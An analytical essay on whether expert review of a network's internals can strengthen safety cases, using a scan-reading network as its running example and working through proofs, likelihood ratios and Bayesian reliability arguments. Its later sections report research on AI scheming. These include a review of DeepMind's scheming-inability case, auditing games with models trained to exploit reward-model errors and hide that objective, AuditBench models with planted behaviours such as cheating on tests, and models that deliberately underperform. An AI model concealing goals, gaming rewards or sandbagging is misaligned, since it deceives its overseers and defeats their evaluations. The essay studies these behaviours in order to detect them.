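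Neither method has an obvious source of calibration questions about the inside of a network. Questions about tumours would test a radiologist's knowledge of tumours, which isn't in doubt, but not their ability to tell a good account of a network from a bad one, which is much less certain. Testing that ability requires networks whose structure someone already knows. These are mostly small networks for artificial tasks, or networks with planted faults, and an expert who does well on them may do badly on a large network trained on real scans. An expert who has seen a planted fault will also recognise it next time, so the same questions can't be reused with that expert.

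Predictions about whether a feature will be active are the best available substitute, because the reviewers can make as many as they like and check them against the network. These predictions test whether an expert understands the descriptions, but not whether the expert can tell which features a safe network should have. For most medical tasks, nobody has a set of correct answers for testing that.

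### A review of a real safety case

An external review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows what organised challenge can add. DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm through "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. To cause such harm, a model would need to be able to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and have some awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

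*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined this argument for about a day a week over three months. Each first read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that the group wouldn't settle on one person's view. Two reviewers then went through every step of the argument, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work, and marked the defeaters on a diagram of the case. The team also worked out for itself how the model might cause harm, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments for why the safety case might fail.

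The claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth has a serious weakness. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an erroneous software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody had hidden anything in either case, and an AI system with access to a similarly powerful process might not need to either.

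The reviewers also separated what the tests showed from what the safety case needed. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model didn't show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. They decided against expressing the strength of the evidence in numbers because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

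At the end of the project, the reviewers reread their first notes and found several good points that nobody had followed up. For example, the safety case treated a model as either able or unable to scheme, when it might be partly able. The reviewers would have lost these points if they had kept only their final list of defeaters.

This is evidence that a small team can find important problems from published documents, with little help from the developer. Nobody reviewed the same case using a different method, so we can't tell whether this one works better than others. Bloomfield had also helped to create the framework that the team used. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe, an approach they recommend to counter developers' bias. This makes false alarms more likely, so developers need a chance to reply, and DeepMind was able to comment on a draft.

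### When a proof can replace the expert

For some networks, a mathematical proof can replace part of the experts' judgement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small networks to prove guarantees about the networks' accuracy. The guarantee can then be used to grade the explanation.

Their main networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can find a network's exact accuracy by trying them all. This exhaustive check is a proof, but it is very long and requires no understanding of the network. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove a similar result with much less computation.

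The researchers found that the networks give larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copy the number that gets the most. They used this explanation to write shorter proofs. In one proof, a computer checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, because in networks of this design, correct answers on those inputs guarantee correct answers on the rest.

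An explanation never covers everything in a network. The proofs assume that whatever it leaves out behaves in the most damaging way possible. A wrong explanation can therefore lead to a weak guarantee, but never to a false one. These are some of the averages for 151 trained networks:

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (tries every input) | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
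| The division of the network into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The explanation of how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same explanation, without the fact that some parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show the benefit of understanding most clearly. Their proofs are about equally long, but the one that uses an extra fact about the network guarantees twice the accuracy. The shorter proofs guarantee less than the longer ones because the explanation is only approximately true, and the proof has to allow for the difference between the explanation and the network. Networks that fitted the explanation more closely tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length.

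*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method can grade explanations of a network's mechanism regardless of how people arrived at them. The method grades an explanation the same way whether an expert finds it convincing or bizarre.

### A dispute over group operations

Compact proofs have also helped with a disagreement about what a network does. The network was given two rearrangements of five objects and had to name the single rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and combining any two of them always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group.

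Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the two matrices. This would make the circle method for modular addition a special case of a more general algorithm. Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment exactly but concluded that the units sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place. In their account, each unit helps to rule a set of answers in or out, and together the units leave only the right one.

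Both accounts came from specialists who had examined the weights. Both made mathematical sense, so an expert in group theory could have approved either one.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described the individual units correctly, but neither had fully explained how the units work together. In Wu and colleagues' account, the matrices rearrange a small set of points, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Groups of units use these points to give each possible answer a score that depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so a network that works this way and is right about one pair of rearrangements is right about all 14,400 pairs.

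They tested the accounts with a program that works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of rearrangements, find a margin by which the idealised network is certain to prefer the right answer to every other answer.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could reduce that margin.
4. Count the pair as correct only if the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

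For example, if the margin is 10 and the real network could reduce it by at most 6, the real network must get that pair right.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds per network and showed that the networks were essentially always right. Proofs from the coset account guaranteed only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%, which is true of any network. Proofs from the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but they guaranteed nothing for about half of the 100.

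When the researchers looked at the networks with no guarantee, they found that many didn't follow the new account. Some, for instance, lacked certain units. Yet all 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions of individual units, so a reviewer who checked only those descriptions would have thought that every network was understood. The researchers discovered this gap in their understanding by trying and failing to write a proof.

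Stander and colleagues ran a series of interventions, and the results fitted their coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that they knew could not work as that account describes, and the results still supported it. They concluded that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it.

With proofs, by contrast, a good guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one is only weak evidence against it, because whoever turns the explanation into a proof may do it badly. Wu and colleagues wrote the proofs for both the coset account and their own, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A review that uses both methods can therefore make up for some of the weaknesses of each.

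### Why the proofs have stayed small

All of these networks have a single main layer, and useful guarantees are harder to prove for networks with more. The proof has to allow for the worst case wherever something is unexplained, so the possible error grows with each layer. If each layer could at most double an error, ten layers could multiply it by 1,024. The errors in a real network may largely cancel out, but the proof can't rely on that unless someone can explain why they do. Even with one layer, when Gross and colleagues simplified several sets of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small, and suggest settling for arguments about typical behaviour instead of the worst case.

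People have also had to write a new kind of proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), published in June, offers a general recipe. It starts from a crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder that finds one set of features for many layers at once, and follows the possible error from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ *K* × error before it + new error from that layer

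*K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same unit at once. In a small language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to a typical unit. Training the crosscoder differently raised this to 80%, but made its reconstruction of the network's activity about 20% less accurate. The recipe gave useful guarantees for single layers, but none for the whole model, and it isn't yet practical for large models.

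Another approach is to prove that a circuit matches the network it came from. Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the full network into one combined network, then use a verification program to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount for a chosen set of images and every small change to them. In their experiments on standard image-recognition networks, circuits found by ordinary sampling stopped matching the full network after tiny changes to the input. A verification proof could assure a radiologist that a circuit matches the network on images close to the chosen ones, but the radiologist would still have to decide whether the circuit is a sensible way to find a tumour.

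Guarantees of accuracy also need a precise definition of the right answer, and there is no such definition for reading scans. The nearest equivalent is a diagnosis that doctors have already confirmed. The hospital can measure the network's accuracy on scans with a confirmed diagnosis just by running it, but still depends on the radiologists' judgement for scans that nobody has diagnosed yet.

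## How much can a favourable judgement add to a safety claim?

If the radiologists approve the hospital's network, how much more confident the hospital should be depends on how often they would approve a faulty one.

Suppose radiologists inspect 200 networks, half of them sound, meaning that they have a sensible structure, and half faulty. If the radiologists approve 90% of the sound networks and 60% of the faulty ones, they approve 90 sound networks and 60 faulty ones, so approval raises the probability that a network is sound from 50% to only 60%. If they approve just 10% of the faulty ones, 90 of the 100 approved networks are sound, so approval raises the probability to 90%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rates for experts who inspect networks.

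The likelihood ratio expresses the difference between the two panels in one number:

likelihood ratio = share of sound networks approved / share of faulty networks approved

odds after approval = odds before approval × likelihood ratio

The ratio is 1.5 for the first panel (90/60) and 9 for the second (90/10). The result also depends on how likely the hospital thought the network was to be sound before the panel judged it. If only one in ten networks is sound, a ratio of 9 raises that probability to only 50%.

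A panel's rejection can be useful evidence that a network is faulty, even if its approval is only weak evidence that a network is sound. The first panel rejects 10% of sound networks and 40% of faulty ones, so its rejection multiplies the odds that a network is faulty by four.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes a method for building safety cases, applies the same principle to evidence in general. The weight given to a piece of evidence must reflect how well it distinguishes a claim from a counterclaim.

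### The price of a high ratio

To justify a ratio of 9, the hospital needs good evidence that its radiologists approve no more than 10% of faulty networks. To provide it, they would have to review about 30 faulty networks and reject every one. Going from even odds to 99.9% would require a ratio of 999. The radiologists would then have to approve fewer than one faulty network in 1,000, and to show this they would have to reject about 3,300 faulty networks without a miss. The skin cancer audit took five hours per network. At that rate, the review would take one radiologist about eight years of full-time work.

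If the hospital knows only that its radiologists approve somewhere between 10% and 60% of faulty networks, a cautious calculation uses 60%. If the hospital has no measurement, it has to allow for the possibility that they approve faulty networks as often as sound ones, in which case their approval adds nothing to the safety claim. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) points out that all methods of calculating confidence in a safety case have this weakness, because the values people put into them are uncertain and subjective.

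Asking more radiologists helps only if they make different mistakes. Three independent approvals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would give a combined ratio of about 3.4 and raise a 50% probability to 77%. But if all three radiologists read the same mistaken description of a feature, the second and third approvals add almost no evidence.

### Combining approval with tests

The hospital will also test the network. Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to combine the test results with the experts' judgement. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as test results arrive. Few people could defend such a detailed starting point. In the conservative version, they specify only the part they can defend and assume that the rest is as unfavourable as possible.

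Let θ be the probability, before testing, that the network never fails in its stated use. The hospital wants to claim that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, could belong to any other failure rates:

- Rates between zero and 1 in 1,000 would make the claim true, so the worst case gives them no probability.
- Rates far above 1 in 1,000 would probably show up in the tests.
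- Rates just above 1 in 1,000 make the claim false and are the hardest of all such rates to detect, so the worst case puts all the remaining probability there.

A network that never fails is certain to pass *n* tests. One that fails just over once in 1,000 cases passes them all with a probability of about 0.999ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the hospital's confidence in its claim after *n* failure-free tests is therefore at least:

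θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × 0.999ⁿ)

After 1,000 tests, 0.999ⁿ is about 0.37. If θ is 0.5, the confidence is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37), or 73%.

| θ before testing | Confidence after 1,000 failure-free tests | Confidence after 3,000 | Tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 95% | about 2,940 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 97% | about 2,540 |
| 0.9 | 96% | 99% | about 750 |

If θ is zero, the formula gives zero no matter how many tests the network passes, because the worst case puts all the probability just above the claimed rate. So some reason for confidence has to come from outside the tests.

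The last column shows how many failure-free tests approval could replace. If approval raised θ from 0.5 to 0.6, it would replace about 400 tests, and if it raised θ from 0.5 to 0.9, about 2,200. In general, a likelihood ratio of *L* replaces about ln(*L*)/*p* tests, where *p* is the failure rate in the claim. For a claim of one failure in a million, a ratio of 9 would replace about 2.2 million tests, which is why inspection is so attractive for rare failures.

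θ is the probability that the network never fails, but the radiologists have judged only whether its structure is sensible, which is a much weaker property. A network can use the right features and give them the wrong weights, as the literature search did with its question about retinoids. Suppose approval makes it 90% likely that the structure is sensible, but only half of the networks with a sensible structure never fail, and all the others eventually do. Then θ is 0.45 instead of 0.9, and 1,000 failure-free tests give 69% confidence instead of 96%. For networks that read scans, the fraction that never fail is probably lower than half.

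### The probability of perfection

The idea of giving a probability that a machine will never fail comes from work on nuclear safety. The Sizewell B power station in Britain has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. The backup is hardwired and far simpler. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) suggested that engineers could give a probability that a system as simple as the backup is "perfect".

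They mean that it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. They avoid the word "correct" because engineers judge correctness against detailed requirements, which may be wrong. A single critical failure in testing disproves perfection, and they hold that engineers must then replace the whole system.

The chance that a main system and its backup both fail is easier to estimate if engineers can judge how likely the backup is to be perfect. They can't simply multiply the two systems' failure rates, because a situation that is hard for one is often hard for the other. But whether the backup is perfect doesn't vary from one situation to the next, so they can multiply the main system's failure rate by the probability that the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does, which makes this product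 an upper limit on the chance that both fail. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of imperfection, the limit is 1 in 100,000.

*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* explains that a probability of perfection is also useful for a single system, because it supports claims about a whole lifetime of use. If this probability, θ, is 0.9, the system has at least a 90% chance of handling any number of cases without a failure. By contrast, a system that fails on average once in 1,000 cases has almost no chance of handling 10,000 without a failure.

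Littlewood and Rushby reserve claims of perfection for very simple systems that engineers have analysed extensively. The best evidence would include a formal specification that captures the critical requirements and a proof that the software meets it. A scan-reading network has neither, and the radiologists' approval doesn't supply them. In a two-part design, such a network would more naturally be the complex main system, with something simpler as the backup.

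### Applying this to deep networks

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) apply conservative Bayesian inference to neural networks in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. They divide a network's error rate into three parts. Some error is unavoidable because people disagree about the right answer in some cases. Some comes from the network's design, which may produce mistakes even with the best possible weights. The rest arises because training may not find those weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers aim to eliminate the last two parts, and they regard a network without them as the counterpart of perfect software.

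Because some errors are unavoidable, it may be unreasonable to think a scan-reading network has any real chance of never failing. But the method also works with a weaker starting belief, such as a probability θ that the network fails at most once in 10,000 cases. If θ is 0.5, this lowers confidence after 1,000 failure-free tests only slightly, from 73% to 71%.

In their example, θ comes mainly from formal verification. A program proves that the network gives the same answer to every input within a small distance of a known example. If these regions cover all but 1 in 10,000 of the inputs the network will receive, the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the program works properly and that all the inputs in a region have the same right answer. θ is the assessor's confidence in those assumptions. Zhao and colleagues left open how to quantify this confidence, but suggested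 that it might involve eliciting expert judgement systematically.

They treat interpretability as a separate property and don't use explanations of the network as a source of θ. They would measure interpretability by how often an explanation agrees with a human one, which measures whether explanations are plausible, not whether they are faithful.

Some of the same researchers then tried to supply the missing starting belief, which they acknowledged is hard to obtain for deep networks. Their method, described in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how often the network is wrong in each, and weights each estimate by how often such inputs occur in use. For points on a square, they needed 62,500 cells. Dividing ten measurements equally finely would take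 about 10²⁴ cells, and a scan has far more than ten pixels. Most of those cells would contain no examples. In such cells, they treated the network's most common answer as correct, so a network that was consistently wrong there would count as right.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed this method further in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, with templates for safety arguments and trials on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. Both projects rely on verification evidence and data about use, not on experts' opinions of a network's internal structure.

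Salako and Muhammad extended the mathematics in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), where they derived worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), they warned about records that show only that a self-driving car's safety monitor made a mistake, and not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. People can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such records even when they try to use them cautiously. A hospital that logs "wrong diagnosis" without separating missed tumours from false alarms could have the same problem.

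### When inspection and testing overlap

Multiplying likelihood ratios counts some evidence twice if the inspection and the tests aren't independent. The simplest case is a panel of radiologists that already knows the test results. Suppose the hospital starts at even odds that the network never fails, and its confidence rises to 73% after the network passes 1,000 tests. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the panel's approval would raise this to 80%. But if the panel approved the network only because it knew the test results, the hospital's confidence should stay at 73%.

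Even if the panel doesn't see the test results, its judgement can overlap with them. The hospital will consider using the network only if it passes the tests, so the relevant false approval rate is the rate among faulty networks that pass. These may be the ones that look sensible. If every serious case in the hospital's collection has the same stamp, a network that relies on the stamp will pass tests on that collection, and the example images may make its features look like features for lesions. Suppose radiologists approve 10% of all faulty networks but 60% of the faulty ones that pass the tests. Approval after testing then has a ratio of 1.5 instead of 9, and the hospital's confidence is 80% instead of 96%. This is another reason to measure false approval on faulty networks that do well on ordinary tests.

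Littlewood and Rushby faced a similar problem with two shutdown systems. If the main system fails a test, assessors may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and then doubt the backup too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability for faults that affect both systems, and assume that the whole system fails if such a fault exists. A hospital could do the same for assumptions that its inspection and its tests share. If it sets aside 5% for the chance that its collection of scans is misleading, 96% confidence falls to about 91%, and further tests on the same collection can never raise it above 95%.

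The tests may also not be independent. If 1,000 scans come from 100 patients, and the network gets either all or none of a patient's scans right, the scans amount to only 100 independent tests. With θ at 0.5, the hospital's confidence is then 52% rather than 73%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that after many tests, assuming they are independent can give the most optimistic figure that a person's starting beliefs allow.

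More failure-free tests can sometimes lower a cautious assessor's confidence, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). This can happen because a system whose failures come in rare clusters can have a longer run of successes than a better system whose failures are scattered. Assigning some probability to the system being perfect prevents this, since a perfect system is always at least as likely as any other to pass every test.

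### A changed network or a changed hospital

The formula assumes that the network stays the same. Retraining after the review undermines the approval as well as the tests, as shown by the language model that lost its pronoun rule. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper cites methods for carrying over some confidence from before a change, but one of them assumes that the change is an improvement, and that assumption must be justified.

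The hospital can change too. Suppose a network never fails on scans from the old machines but fails on 1 in 100 scans from a new one. If the new machine produces 1% of the scans, the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the hospital buys more of the new machines and they produce half the scans, the rate rises to 1 in 200, even though the network is the same. Rueß and Burton (2022) warn in *Safe AI* that the conditions of use can also drift into situations that the designers never considered.

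If a network never fails in its stated use, changing the mix of cases would not affect it, as long as they were all within that use. This is another advantage of perfection over a low failure rate, but the radiologists would have to state the permitted machines and patients before the review. The safety case should also list the assumption that the scans still resemble those in the review, and confidence in its main claim should fall when there is reason to doubt that assumption. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) shows one way to recalculate this confidence as belief in an assumption weakens.

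### When is a simplified account true enough?

The radiologists approved a simplified account of the network. Whether the simplification matters depends on the decision. Suppose an account is detailed enough to give its own diagnosis for every scan. Then:

network's failure rate ≤ account's failure rate + rate at which the two disagree

If the account is always right and agrees with the network on 99% of scans, the network is wrong on at most 1%. That supports a claim of at most one failure in 50 scans, but not one in 1,000, because the network could be wrong on every scan where the two disagree, which would be ten times as many failures as the claim allows. Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules were good enough for learning about DNA, but they left out most of their network's mistakes, so they were not good enough for finding out where it goes wrong.

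The hospital can measure disagreement on scans that nobody has diagnosed, since it only has to compare two outputs. The difficulty is getting an account that produces a diagnosis, which a list of 100 approved features does not do.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that safety cases should identify and justify each of their simplifications. They borrow the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that isn't literally true but is true enough to improve understanding. They try this on an imaginary company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI model to write the robots' software. The company considers reusing DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 couldn't cause severe harm through scheming.

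The team found four candidates for felicitous falsehoods in that argument, including the assumption that an AI's stealth is equivalent to a human's, but none qualified. Three lacked sufficient evidence and became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth. These simplifications concerned an AI's abilities rather than the inside of a network, but the same check would suit the radiologists' account. The radiologists would have to explain why what each simplification leaves out can't change the decision.

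The exercise also shows the risk of reusing a favourable verdict in a new setting. DeepMind had made its case for use inside Google, under Google's oversight, and the reviewers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion. The robot company had none of that oversight, and its limit was $10 million or any death. Barrett and colleagues therefore wrote a new case that depended mostly on other safeguards, such as physical limits on the robots. It covered a specified version of the model with specified tools and permissions. After any update, the model could not add code until it passed the checks again.

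### Testing the person who decides

The person who decides whether to use a network is often neither the researcher nor the domain expert. A hospital's medical director may rely on radiologists who rely on a researcher's descriptions. Barrett and colleagues would allow this, provided that people say where they rely on others and why that is justified.

They also want evidence that decision-makers understand the case, and they devised tests of whether someone can reason about it, explain it, predict what would weaken it, challenge it and revise it. In one test, an expert plants two or three errors in an analysis, and the decision-maker has to find them without knowing how many there are. In another, the expert prepares changes the decision-maker hasn't seen, such as halving the number of human overseers, and the decision-maker predicts in writing how each would affect the case before seeing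 the answer. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so there is no evidence that passing them leads to better decisions.

Decision-makers also keep a register of what they don't understand, and record whether the decision depends on it. The robot company's team listed the internal architecture of Gemini 2.5 and judged that the decision didn't depend on understanding it. They judged that the decision did depend on how well the oversight controls performed, which they hadn't been able to measure. A hospital director could reasonably record that the decision doesn't depend on understanding the scan reader's features if the hospital's case relied on second readers and alarms, but not if it relied on the radiologists' approval.

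One member of the team was uneasy about how complete the argument seemed, and wrote that a good argument can "produce the feeling of understanding faster than the understanding actually arrives". In the experiments with clinicians, explanations raised their confidence more than their accuracy, which suggests that this unease was sensible.

### Three uses of approval

How good the radiologists' judgement has to be depends on what the hospital does with it.

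**Choosing what to test** requires the least from an expert's judgement. If a radiologist suspects that the network responds to the brand of scanner, the researcher can compare scans from different machines. A mistaken suspicion wastes some time. If the radiologist misses a fault, the hospital is no worse off, as long as it never skips tests because an expert approved the network. The dermatologists' audit led researchers to test the effect of colour in this way. Dong and colleagues distinguish tests for finding faults from tests for estimating reliability. Tests chosen because of a suspicion are the first kind, so the hospital can't add them to its 1,000 random cases when it calculates a failure rate.

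A favourable judgement can help support a bounded claim, such as "in this version of the network, at these hospitals, the stamp changes no more than one diagnosis in 1,000". The radiologists decide that the stamp is irrelevant and recognise it in a feature that a researcher has described as something else. Most of the evidence for the claim then comes from interventions on a random sample of scans. The radiologists' false approval rate still matters for cues that nobody thought to test, so the hospital should measure that rate and include it in the safety case. If the claim is false, a second reader may still catch the mistakes.

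When approval is the main ground for deployment, it has to make up for tests that the hospital can't do. The hospital can test a claim of one failure in 1,000, so it doesn't need to rely on approval. For a claim of one in a million, it would need approval to have a high likelihood ratio for the claim that the network never, or almost never, fails. No study has measured such a ratio, even for the weaker claim that a network's structure is sensible.

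Approval would also be only one part of the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of an argument with seven components, all of which must hold. To have 95% confidence in the fragment, the team needed 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). If one component had only the 96% that a very good panel and 1,000 tests might provide, confidence in the fragment would fall to 92%. Independent arguments for the same claim could improve these figures, but the team found it hard to justify confidence as high as 99.3% in any component.

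A hospital that can't meet this standard can still introduce the network in stages. It might start with a second reader checking every scan, and relax the checks as failure-free cases accumulate. According to Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper, Bishop and colleagues have worked out how to combine conservative Bayesian inference with staged deployment of self-driving cars, so that risk stays limited while there is little evidence. The hospital could then use the radiologists' approval to help decide whether to try the first stage, and the results of each stage to decide whether to go on to the next.

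## Does the approach carry over to general-purpose language models?

Radiologists can review a network that finds tumours because they know what finding a tumour involves. A general-purpose language model has no single task. A hospital might use one model to summarise patients' notes, draft letters and fix its booking software, while other people use the same model to write novels. The review of the scan reader began with a list of what the network should and must not rely on. Nobody knows how to write that list for a language model, because nobody can work out from such a mixture of tasks which quantities the model ought to represent or which steps it ought to follow.

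Even deciding which features would be a bad sign is hard. A model needs some representation of deception to follow a detective story or warn someone about a scam, so a feature for deception is not necessarily alarming. The concern is that the model might use it to deceive the person it is working for, and a description of the feature isn't enough to tell whether it does.

No profession has the necessary knowledge, either. A doctor can judge the features a model uses to answer medical questions, but medical training doesn't help in judging whether the model is hiding an aim from its developers. The people who make that judgement are mostly AI researchers, often at the company that built the model. The same team may extract the features, name them and decide whether they are acceptable, in which case the review lacks the independent view that a radiologist brings.

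Developers have written partial substitutes for a specification. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, includes a request that Claude behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Researchers can turn this into a claim about internal structure, namely that recognising a test should not change what the model does. This claim has the same form as "the hospital's stamp must not change the diagnosis", and researchers can check it the same way, by suppressing the model's representation of being tested and seeing whether the output changes. Most of what developers want from a model, such as honesty and good judgement, is much harder to turn into a claim about internal structure.

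### More structure than anyone can read

Researchers extracted 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and the list was incomplete. One person would need about 280 years of full-time work to read them all at one minute each. In practice, language models write the descriptions of features and people read a small selection.

The descriptions have often disappointed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how optimism about feature lists faded in 2024 and 2025. A feature that seemed to mean "God", for example, might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. The lists generally worked no better than simpler methods for practical tasks such as lie detection.

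In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had been too pessimistic. He had co-written *Zoom In*, which described a unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks that much of the field, himself included, misread such evidence. *I Can See Everything*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire also found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's error by only 2.9%.

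Some OpenAI employees called this a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic. Mowshowitz took a middle position, and testingthewaters noted that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the result holds for their unpublished designs. If it does, experts could trust descriptions of individual neurons more, but they would still have far too many neurons to read and would need to work out how the neurons combine. The medical search system ranked a passage about acne above the right answer because it wrongly combined features that were each reasonable.

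### Evidence that something is absent

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models from within the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
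- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The second and third claims are that something is absent. An audit that finds nothing supports them only if the auditors would probably have found subversion had there been any, so both depend on something like the fourth claim.

The strength of a clean audit as evidence depends on the share of hidden aims that auditors find, and can be measured with the likelihood ratio from the scan-reader example. If auditors find 90% of hidden aims and never raise a false alarm, a clean result is ten times as likely for a model with no hidden aim as for a model with one. If they find only half, it is twice as likely. They would have to find 99% to reach a ratio of 100. To show that they can, they would have to audit about 300 models with planted aims and find the aim in every one.

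Reading features at random doesn't avoid this problem. If an expert read 3,000 random features of the 34 million and found nothing wrong, up to about 34,000 (one in 1,000) could still be unsuitable. A hidden aim might involve only a handful. A targeted search is a better use of the expert's time, but it covers only the aims that somebody thought to look for.

### Teams against a hidden objective

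In an auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model and other groups, who don't know what it is, try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run at Anthropic. During training, a second network called a reward model often scores a language model's answers. Marks and colleagues taught a language model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model learned to aim for high scores from reward models in general, and it also exploited errors it had been taught about but never rewarded for exploiting. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective.

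Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches through the training data. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

This is the best evidence that people with internal access can find a hidden objective in a language model. It is weaker evidence for the value of inspection itself, because the successful teams also had the training data, which described the errors the model had learned to exploit. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often auditors miss something. The result resembles the COVID-19 audits, in which people found a real fault by combining inspection with experiments.

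In another game, from 2025, auditors looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that access from outside was again not enough to identify them.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a large set of models and had an AI agent audit them. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one copy favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the known tests.

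They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others learned from 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two methods of training against confession, this gave 56 models.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and the researchers usually gave it one additional tool. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool and ended each audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if another language model judged that at least one of the ten guesses was right.

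| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text, with a second AI writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message, with a second AI's help | 53.2% |
| Put words at the start of the model's answer, with a second AI's help | 51.6% |
| Read results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

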